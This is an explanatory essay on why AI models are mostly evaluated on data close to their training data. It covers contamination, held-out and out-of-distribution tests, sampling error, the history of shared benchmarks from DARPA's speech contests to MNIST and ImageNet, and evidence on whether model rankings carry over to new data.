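# Why AI Models Are Tested on Data Close to Their Training Data, and What Would Change It

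## What it means for a test to be close to the training data

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from examples. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and then on smaller collections of instructions, example answers and graded attempts. To test and compare models, developers and outside researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by benchmark score or by users' votes.

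Many benchmark questions resemble the material that models learn from, and some repeat it outright. A score on such a test often measures something narrower than "mathematical reasoning" or "coding ability". How well the score predicts a model's performance on other kinds of work depends on how far the test is from the training data, so that distance needs a clear definition.

### Distributions and held-out tests

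A distribution is the process that produces examples, together with the probability of each example it can produce. For example, a teacher might write word problems for ten-year-olds. About half are about shopping, a third are about journeys, and the rest are about time, and nearly all have whole-number answers. Those habits make up the teacher's distribution. Two of this teacher's worksheets can come from the same distribution even if they share no questions, while a worksheet from a colleague who likes fractions and diagrams comes from a different one.

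Suppose a developer collects 10,000 of the first teacher's problems, shuffles them, trains a model on 9,000 and sets 1,000 aside. The 1,000 are a held-out test set, meaning examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance. They are also a same-distribution test, because they come from the same process as the training data. The colleague's worksheet would be an out-of-distribution test, because its items come from a process that differs from training in a stated way (here, the fractions and diagrams). A held-out test isn't necessarily out of distribution, since its items can closely resemble the training data even though the model never trained on them.

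### Five degrees of distance

Suppose the training data contains this problem and its solution: A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 95. How many pencils remain? The answer is 168 − 95 = 73. A test item can be at any of five distances from this problem.

| Relation to the training problem | Test item | What the training problem still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Identical item | The same text with the same numbers | The answer |
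| Reworded item | A bakery fills 14 trays with a dozen rolls each and sells 95 rolls. How many are left? | The calculation and the answer |
| New item of the same task and format | A cyclist rides 18 km on each of five days and 25 km on the sixth. How far short of 150 km is the total? | The type of question and the form of the answer |
| New task in the same subject | A pupil writes "14 × 12 = 178, and 178 − 95 = 83". Which step is wrong? | The arithmetic, but not what to do with it |
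| New subject or setting of use | A school office asks a model to reorder supplies from old invoices, a note about a damaged delivery and emails from teachers who disagree about what is left | Some arithmetic, inside work that nobody has set out as a question |

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close rewordings in training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of two kinds of duplicate. An exact duplicate contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same logical core in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Some cases are less clear. If the pencil problem is changed to 17 boxes and 60 pencils, the answer changes, but a model that has properly learned the original can still solve it.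 By that test, the changed version would probably still count as a semantic duplicate.

The cyclist problem involves no contamination. A developer who trains on thousands of problems like it is training on the test task, which means using the same kind of material as a benchmark but not its items. The difference between a new item and a new task matters a good deal in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues found that gains from training on duplicates often extended to a benchmark's other items but mostly not to related benchmarks.

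Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide a scale for the near end of this range in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 64 programming-contest problems and tested it at increasing distances from them: the original problems; the same problems with the solution required in C++ instead of Python; the same computation under an entirely new story; a different problem from the same algorithmic family; and a recent contest problem with no intended link to the original. They compared two training methods at points where the model scored about 70% on the originals with each. One method trained the model to imitate reference solutions, and the other, reinforcement learning, had it write its own solutions and rewarded those that passed the tests.

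The two methods would have tied on a test of the original problems alone. In C++, the model trained by imitation solved 44% of the problems and the model trained by reinforcement solved 63%. When the problems were given a new story, they solved 29% and 43%. The model had already solved 29% of these before any of this training, so imitation produced no gain that survived a change of story. On the unlinked problems, the two trained models solved 20% and 34%, and the untrained model solved 22%. Even these are contest problems with the usual layout and automatic grading, so the furthest test on the scale still uses new items of the same task and format. The scale includes nothing comparable to the pupil's faulty working or the school office.

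### What a held-out score licenses

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when a score on held-out questions supports a claim about untested ones. The test score is an average over the questions in the set. People want to know the expected score, which is the average the model would reach over an unlimited supply of questions from the same process. The test score is a sound estimate of the expected score if the test data are independent of the model (which rules out training on them), if the questions are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. For instance, the inference can still hold after some reuse of a test set, but with wider error bounds.

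"Enough" has a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers report a standard error beside every score. The standard error is the typical gap between the score on one random sample of questions and the expected score. For questions marked right or wrong it is

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the fraction correct and n the number of questions. A model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly has p = 0.8, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = √0.00032 ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 3.5 points, and an interval from 76.5% to 83.5%. If evaluators drew many such samples of 500, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the expected score.

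This margin assumes that the 500 questions were drawn independently. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. In the extreme case, where 500 questions cover 100 passages and the model gets all the questions on each passage either right or wrong, the test provides only as much evidence as 100 independent questions, and the margin grows to 7.8 points.

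The formula depends only on p and n, so it doesn't account for questions from another process. If the 500 questions came from the teacher's worksheets, a score of 80% plus or minus 3.5 points is compatible with the model getting 95% or 40% of school supply orders right. Using 50,000 worksheet problems would shrink the margin to about a third of a point, but it would not narrow the range of possible success rates on supply orders.

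A new test set can depart from the original process even when researchers try to copy it. ImageNet is a benchmark of labelled photographs that guided research on image recognition for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce its distribution in 2019 by copying the original collection method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking held. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were put together.

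In *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider population of similar questions. Conclusions that go beyond similar questions need further evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" for inferring performance on other benchmarks, which requires evidence that scores hold up when the data and the problem change. They use "conceptualization" for inferring a broad ability, such as image classification, which requires evidence that the benchmark measures that ability.

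### Difficulty, novelty and secrecy

A test can be hard and still be close to the training data. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers without a calculator is hard, but it is close to a training set full of multiplication. The supply order is far from any worksheet, even though an office clerk would find it easy. The distinction matters most when a benchmark reaches saturation, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Harder questions will spread the scores out again, but they may not move the test any farther from the training data. Human judgments of difficulty also don't carry over well to models. When NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of demanding science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

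A test's difficulty is related to its distance from the training data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports that, on six benchmarks, learning carried over less well as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder.

By the measure used in these 2025 experiments, a test of easy questions can be distant from a training set of hard ones. Difficulty and distance also tend to rise together by accident. In the programming study, the average contest rating rose from 1706 for the original problems to 2076 for the unlinked ones. This is a reason to compare each score with the untrained model's score at the same level, as Zhang and colleagues did.

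A test can be new and still be close to the training data. A model that takes next year's mathematics contest on the day it is released cannot have seen the questions before, though some may resemble older problems by chance. The builders of a refreshed test keep it new in the same way, by regularly replacing old questions with newly written ones. But the contest's syllabus, style and answer format follow decades of past papers, so a model trained on those papers has already practiced the same kind of task.

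A hidden test set, whose questions the builder withholds from model developers, can also be close to the training data. If a builder writes 1,000 questions, publishes a random 500 and hides the rest, no developer can train on the hidden half, but practice on the public half is still practice for the hidden half because the same process produced both. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), argue that a developer who knows which tasks an evaluator will test has reason to concentrate on those tasks even if no item leaks. NIST's AITE programme tests models on datasets that developers cannot access and invites researchers and domain experts to contribute them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026). How far those datasets are from any developer's training data depends on what the contributors provide.

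A familiar exam in a rarely used language is harder to classify as close or distant. The pencil problem translated into Estonian, for example, has the same content but is distant in language. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares machine-translated versions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with native exams in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Translation cannot add content that MMLU lacks, and the paper's hypothesis is that a translated exam works best where the native exam covers similar knowledge and worst where the native exam focuses heavily on local knowledge. A model could therefore do well on MMLU in Lithuanian and badly on questions about Lithuania. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) treats generalisation across tasks, languages and domains as separate types. A single number for distance would be misleading because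 a test can be close to the training data in one of these respects and far from it in another.

### Out of distribution with respect to what

The reference for the teacher's worksheets is the 9,000 training problems, but the reference for a commercial language model is less clear. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model is trained in several stages, each with its own data, so an input can be close to the data from one stage and far from the data from another. The paper gives the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format. There may be many similar instructions in the general text used for pretraining but none in the data later used to teach the model to follow instructions. If the model then fails, the problem is in following the instruction rather than a lack of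 knowledge, and the two problems need different remedies.

The other difficulty is outsiders' limited access to training data. Wang and colleagues call a training distribution fully observable if outsiders can get a representative sample, partially observable if they have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable if they have no sample. The pretraining data of proprietary models are often partially observable or unobservable. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include almost any public kind of question, and outsiders cannot check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

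Researchers have found partial ways around this problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors. It then adds typing errors, which the model has almost certainly never seen, but this is a toy setting. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, measures how much its material overlaps with the training data of open models. It estimates that at least 90% of these models have an overlap of no more than 5%, and extends the argument to closed models. That extension holds only to the extent that closed developers train on similar data, which outsiders cannot check.

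A claim that a test is out of distribution is therefore usable only if it specifies which data the test is being compared with and how the test differs from them. For example, someone with access to a model's fine-tuning data could check the claim that a test is out of distribution with respect to those data because they contain no task of finding errors in someone else's working. When a model's training data are undisclosed, calling a test "out of distribution" without these details mostly reflects what the test builder expects.

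### The parties

Developers know the most about what a model has trained on, and they choose which results to announce. They can run many tests or model variants and publish only the favourable results. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) count this selective reporting among the main weaknesses of current practice in *Benchmarking is Broken*. Developers also tend to have private tests that never become public, while evaluators know only some of the tasks that matter to society. Truong and colleagues base their analysis on this difference in information.

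Benchmark builders, who may work at universities, companies or non-profit groups, write the test items and so set the initial distance between the test and the training data. Leaderboard operators decide which models may enter, how often, and what counts towards the ranking. Buyers use the results to choose a model, which will eventually have to do their work, such as the supply orders rather than the worksheets.

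Regulators now depend on the same tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks in its accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Regulators need public bodies or outside firms to run the tests. An evaluator is independent, in the strict sense, if the developer being tested does not control its pay, access or publication rights. The US government's evaluators, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, list as an open research question whether current evaluations "generalize to other domains and real-world settings".

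Truong and colleagues mention that OpenAI, which develops models, has also invested in building benchmarks, including FrontierMath. One company can therefore have a stake in both a test's results and its questions.

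## How the shared test set became the field's standard of proof

Benchmarking took its modern form in the 1980s, in a US government programme that kept the test questions from the people building the systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) chose the problems and paid for the research, university and company teams built speech recognisers, and NIST prepared the data and ran the tests. Researchers still use scores but have since dropped most of the safeguards, and many of today's incentives come from that change.

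### Why funders wanted a test

DARPA had long funded AI by picking eminent people and leaving them alone. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on interviews and archives, reports that the agency's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. Grantees kept a "code of silence" in front of them, so a manager might have to guess from how nervous the speakers looked which projects were failing.

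Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, said it appealed to funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline. Funding for computational linguistics mostly stopped from 1970 to 1986, except for one more attempt at speech recognition between 1972 and 1975.

A numerical test answered Pierce's complaint. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and writes that no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. His article is a tribute to Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who ran the programme, but Koch and Peterson largely agree with it in their history. However, they credit Wayne's colleague Allen Sears with proposing the scheme in 1985, and say Wayne organised the first contest in 1987.

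### The common task

DARPA invented a method that the linguist Mark Liberman, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, calls a "common task". Researchers get a formal metric and shared training data, and they compete openly. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science*, calls this framework the "crucial but unappreciated methodology" behind the success of predictive modelling. Donoho's version includes a referee, who keeps the test data from the competitors and reports each entry's score.

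In the speech contests, a system's score was the share of words it transcribed correctly from recordings its builders had not seen. The winner got the grant, and every team had to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, set a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the statistical model won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based system decisively, which settled a debate that had gone on for years.

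*Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, quotes Church's recollection that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. Researchers who work that way need their own test set, because nobody can run a refereed test with fresh recordings every hour.

### From a refereed test to a download

DARPA's programme supplied one of the first shared test sets. TIMIT, a speech collection released on CD-ROM in December 1988, holds ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. The recordings were already divided into a training part and a test part, and both were on the disc. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, so the test data was close to the training data.

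Around the same time, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), began collecting datasets and offering them free over the internet. The UCI repository quickly became popular because it was easy to use and let researchers compare their results with earlier ones. As a result, researchers began ranking methods by their results on a dataset's test set, a practice Hardt and Recht call the "dataset-as-benchmark paradigm" in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

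MNIST, a set of handwritten digits published in 1998, shows how this practice could bring a test closer to its training data. NIST's original collection took its training digits from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high-school students. By the definitions used here, that was an out-of-distribution test, with a stated difference in who did the writing. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and split the digits again, so both parts contained both groups' handwriting. This had a good statistical justification, since a score on the original split depends partly on how the employees' handwriting differs from the students'. But a bank or post office that buys a digit reader needs it to work on strangers' handwriting, and the new split no longer tested that. MNIST became one of the best-known benchmarks in the field.

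A yearly contest based on the ImageNet photographs ran from 2010 to 2017. Researchers today usually use "ImageNet" to mean the data from the 2012 contest, so the annual contest has become a fixed test. GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine language-understanding tasks, kept a little more of the old design. Anyone could download the questions, but its builders withheld the test answers and scored entries on a server.

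Hidden tests survived mainly in prize contests. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for better film recommendations and held back about three million ratings. It used half for a running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner. The company Kaggle later ran hundreds of contests in a similar way. These contests needed a sponsor with money and private data, and sharing that data could expose people's identities. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after researchers identified some subscribers in the first contest's data.

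Most published research had no such sponsor. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a modern predictive benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. Their list does not include Donoho's referee. The person who wants a good score now usually runs the test, and can run it many times before choosing which result to publish. Statistics textbooks have warned against this since at least 1973, and one advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. *Datasets* reports that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

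### What reviewers ask for

*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s, but that a decade later it was unusual to omit one. Koch and Peterson go further, writing that state-of-the-art results, meaning the best scores yet published on a benchmark, became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine-learning venues. Their evidence comes from interviews and documents rather than a count of reviewers' decisions, so it is better evidence that the norm existed than of how strong it was.

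Reviewers have good reason to prefer familiar tests. An author who brings a new dataset may have chosen it because the new method does well on it. *Datasets* points out that a well-known benchmark makes that kind of cherry-picking harder. Rival methods' scores on a well-known benchmark are also already published.

This also makes it more work for authors to test on data unlike the training data. Suppose a researcher believes that a new digit reader copes unusually well with unfamiliar handwriting. Testing that claim means collecting digits from a new group of writers, running the rival methods on them, and persuading reviewers that the comparison was fair, whereas a test on MNIST needs only one number to set beside the published ones. Even then, reviewers may reject the paper if the method comes second on MNIST. This can happen even though both the author and the reviewers may be acting sensibly.

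The norm also affects which methods researchers try. Koch and Peterson argue that the safest career choice is to start from the current best method and change it slightly. They also say that, in papers, tables of accuracy alone largely replaced learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. This left researchers fewer ways to show that a method learned from less data.

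Koch and Peterson traced the effect through 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Publications on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, rose sharply from 2013, while work on other methods stagnated. Benchmarks were only part of the cause, because graphics chips, large datasets and corporate money also favoured deep learning. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, describes a loop in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that researchers found it hard to judge them any other way.

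*Position* (2026) repeats the complaint, arguing that machine-learning research should centre on ideas but that the field often judges work by benchmark numbers instead. Companies have also adopted the habit, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks highlighted today serve market positioning more than scientific measurement.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

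If authors gain from using tests that reviewers recognise, research should concentrate on a few datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. They grouped papers by task, such as face recognition, and measured concentration within each group with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. A value of 0 means papers use all the group's datasets equally often, and 1 means they all use the same one.

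The coefficient is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. For example, if researchers use five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times, the average difference between pairs is 24 and the average use is 20, which gives 24 / (2 × 20) = 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

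Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions also accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in 26,535 papers. Many groups tested on datasets made for other tasks. In more than half of the computer-vision groups, such datasets made up at least 71.9% of dataset use. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for that task.

These figures describe research before ChatGPT, and the trend towards concentration was weaker in language tasks, which matter most for today's models. Koch and colleagues consider some concentration healthy, since a field needs time with a benchmark to learn what it measures, and large datasets are expensive to build. The study shows how many claims of progress rested on the same few splits and were therefore untested on whatever those splits left out. It did not measure how far any test was from its training data.

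### Why it worked anyway

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt accepts most of the standard criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and favour large companies. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. Yet competition on benchmarks drove the field's progress for decades, while researchers ignored the rule that test data should be kept in a vault and put their test sets online.

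The rule guards against mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose researchers test 1,000 digit-recognition models, each with a true error rate of 1%, on MNIST's 10,000 test digits. The standard error of each measured error rate is about 0.1 percentage points. If the models' mistakes were independent, the luckiest of the 1,000 would score an error rate of about 0.7%, and its makers could announce an improvement that did not exist. Researchers who use each score to design the next model could in principle mislead themselves further.

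The MNIST leaderboard of February 1999 ran from 12% error for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best neural network. Luck could reorder the entries near the top, several of which were a tenth of a point apart, but it could not produce the gap between the top and the bottom. Hardt attributes the wider success of benchmarks to the rankings they produced. Models' scores did not carry over to new datasets, but their order mostly did, and researchers needed the order to choose which method to build on. Hardt adds that the field succeeded "mostly by sheer luck", as nobody had worked out in advance why benchmarks should work.

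Shared tests appealed to researchers partly because they were convenient, but they also changed minds, which more careful tests might not have done. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning that was overcome only by striking results on a widely understood benchmark. Kyunghyun Cho, interviewed for the same survey, sees nothing special about academic benchmarks and thinks researchers could do much better if they weren't lazily maximising their number of publications.

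Shared tests also let outsiders compete. A contestant in the Netflix contest, known only by the pseudonym Simon Funk, is often credited with showing how well matrix factorisation could predict film ratings. Other researchers had proposed it for films by 1998, but the leaderboard made its advantage clear. In an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science's 2011 meeting, Liberman wrote that shared testing began as protection against fraud, and that its most important effects may be lower barriers to entry and faster scientific communication.

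However, a shared test settles a dispute only for data like its own. In the 1990s a rival method, the support vector machine, did about as well as neural networks on NIST's handwritten digits. Researchers treated this tie as evidence about the methods in general, and it was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Neural networks later did clearly better on ImageNet, a larger and more varied problem.

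These successes also depended on everyone training on the same data, a part of DARPA's design that remained after the referee was gone. A higher score on MNIST or ImageNet was therefore evidence of a better method. Developers of large language models, however, each assemble their own training data. As Hardt observes, a weaker model can now outrank a stronger one because its training prepared it better for the test.

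## The case for testing on the same distribution

Researchers who test models on familiar data can defend the practice on better grounds than convenience. Their best argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A same-distribution score is the only kind that comes with a statistical guarantee.
2. Countless distributions lie outside the training data, so any choice among them is open to dispute.
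3. Models that rank higher on the familiar test usually rank higher on new tests too.
4. The familiar test is therefore the fair common yardstick.

This argument worked well for researchers comparing image classifiers trained on the same photographs. It is weaker for language models, and it doesn't help much in deciding whether a system is good enough to use.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is the sampling margin, such as the 3.5 points either side of a score of 80% on 500 questions. The formula for that margin doesn't involve the training data, so any random sample from a process the tester can specify comes with the same guarantee. If the school office drew 500 of its own supply orders at random and graded a model on them, the score would have the same kind of margin for supply orders. The main advantage of the familiar test is that it takes less work, because the developer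 already has the data, whereas somebody would have to collect and grade the supply orders.

Theory does little to carry a score from one process to another. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of the bound:

|acc(D) − acc(D′)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here acc(D) is a model's accuracy on the training distribution, acc(D′) is its accuracy on another distribution, and d is a distance between the two distributions. For example, d can be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of examples. If the teacher never uses fractions and the colleague uses them in 60% of problems, the distance is at least 0.6. If a model scores 80% on the teacher's problems, the bound doesn't rule out any score from 20% to 100% on the colleague's.

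*Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that the guarantee no longer holds in theory once researchers repeatedly use a test set to shape their models. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in practice across 120 Kaggle contests. Much as Netflix did, Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, used for the running leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the winner. Contestants who had tuned their entries to the public part would do worse on the private part. The drop in accuracy was typically under one percentage point, even among the best entries.

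Most of the exceptions had an identifiable cause. One contest had only 100 examples in its private test data. In another, on decoding brain recordings, the public and private test data came from different people. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that a change of distribution may be a more pressing problem than reuse of a test set. Their result supports held-out testing, but it comes from contests whose hosts withheld the answers. When a language model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include the answers to a test.

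### Choosing a different test

Defenders are right that the choice of a distant test is open to dispute. A developer whose model does badly at finding errors in pupils' working can reasonably ask why the evaluator didn't test it on supply orders instead. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compared model rankings on different sets of questions that supposedly test the same skill, allowing for noise from small samples. The rankings barely differed for some uses but diverged sharply for others.

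But the familiar test also reflects its builders' choices. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet's test set. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period, hired crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and then drew 10,000 images. Every model did much worse on the new images. When the researchers instead kept only the easiest candidate images, the scores returned almost exactly to their original levels. ImageNet scores therefore depended heavily on how the original builders had filtered their pictures.

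Stating what the model is for also resolves much of the dispute over which data to test it on. If a hospital wants to know whether a system works on its patients, the obvious test data is data from those patients, and the developer has little ground to object. The choice of test data is hardest to defend when a single score is meant to measure general ability, and this is also true of data close to the training data.

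### Rankings that carried over

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from image classifiers of the 2010s, and the ImageNet replication is the best-known example. The top model on the original test fell from about 83% to 72%. By the researchers' estimate, the loss was equal to about five years of progress. Yet AlexNet, in 64th place on the original test, was also 64th on the new one. A straight line described the relationship well:

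new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two scores into the effect of reusing the old test set, the difference between the two processes that produced the images, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point either way. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. AlexNet dropped by 12.5 points and the top model by 10.7. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most trial and error. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images.

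Miller and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in other settings. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on its training distribution against its accuracy on a second distribution, after stretching both scales near 0% and 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the second distribution that a straight line accounts for.

| What changed between training and test | Models | R² |
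|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), collected again by a similar process | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

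Neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line for the small photographs. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along the line but not off it. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems adds a more extreme case, ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. The main ImageNet-era designs, trained on it from scratch, finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Because each model was retrained on the new data, this shows that the ranking of *methods* carried over, whereas a buyer usually has to use a model without retraining it.

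The Kaggle study is weaker evidence on this point than some of its readers suggest. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites it as showing that public leaderboard results predicted the order of entries on private data well. But Roelofs and colleagues studied scores instead of changes in rank, because entries with almost equal scores can swap places by chance.

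### Where rankings broke down

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that arise naturally, such as a change of hospital, camera or year. The satellite and animal photographs in the table come from this collection, as does Camelyon17-WILDS, where a model has to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains breast cancer. The model trains on slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another hospital, which stains and scans its tissue differently.

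Miller and colleagues found no reliable linear relationship between accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the new one. Each patch either contains a tumour or doesn't, so random guessing would score 50%. The spread remained wide after averaging ten training runs of each model. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

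The correlation can even become negative, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features in the training data can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can raise its score on mislabelled data by using irrelevant details, and those details then cause errors when the data change.

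D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a more general problem. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but work differently inside. Because the held-out test can't distinguish these models, arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

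The simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. One disease might have β = 1.2 per day and D = 1 day, and another β = 0.25 per day and D = 20 days. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so early cases rise by about 22% a day. A forecaster who fits a model to the early weeks and tests it on held-out days from those weeks cannot tell the two diseases apart. Yet the first disease peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48%.

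Image classifiers have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting values and the order of the training data. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, enough for one copy to get 24% right and another 15%. A copy's ordinary score was almost useless for predicting how it would handle the damaged pictures. Its score on one kind of damage was also a poor predictor of its scores on others, which supports the complaint that choosing a different distant test would have produced a different winner.

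The effect also shows up in medicine. The same researchers built 1,000 genetic scores to predict pressure inside the eye, differing only in which of several near-duplicate genetic markers they used. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their accuracy varied far more among participants the study classed as non-British, and the correlation between the scores' accuracy rankings in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

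These results are compatible with the straight lines that Recht and Miller found. The models in the ImageNet replication ranged from 21% to 83% on the original test, and a gap that large usually remains when the pictures change. D'Amour's 50 copies, however, had nearly equal scores. A familiar test works well for separating a strong method from a weak one but is much less useful for choosing between close rivals, which is the choice a buyer comparing the leading models usually faces.

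### Rankings of language models

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that developers of language models now report dozens of benchmarks with each release, including 43 rows of them for Kimi K2.5. Its program, BenchPress, predicts a model's missing scores from the ones already known. The predictions put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, allowing a margin of five points on the true scores. The benchmarks evidently share a good deal of information. But a program fitted to existing benchmark results can't show that those results carry over to work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

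In narrower studies, the top models stay the same across datasets more often than the rest of the ranking does. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven models on adding logging statements, the lines of code that record what a program is doing. The same two models ranked highest in all six programming-language ecosystems, but the order below them and the level of performance varied. *SHELF* (2026) ranked embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and classification, on synthetic library data and two natural collections. The rankings were similar across all three, but closest between the two natural collections.

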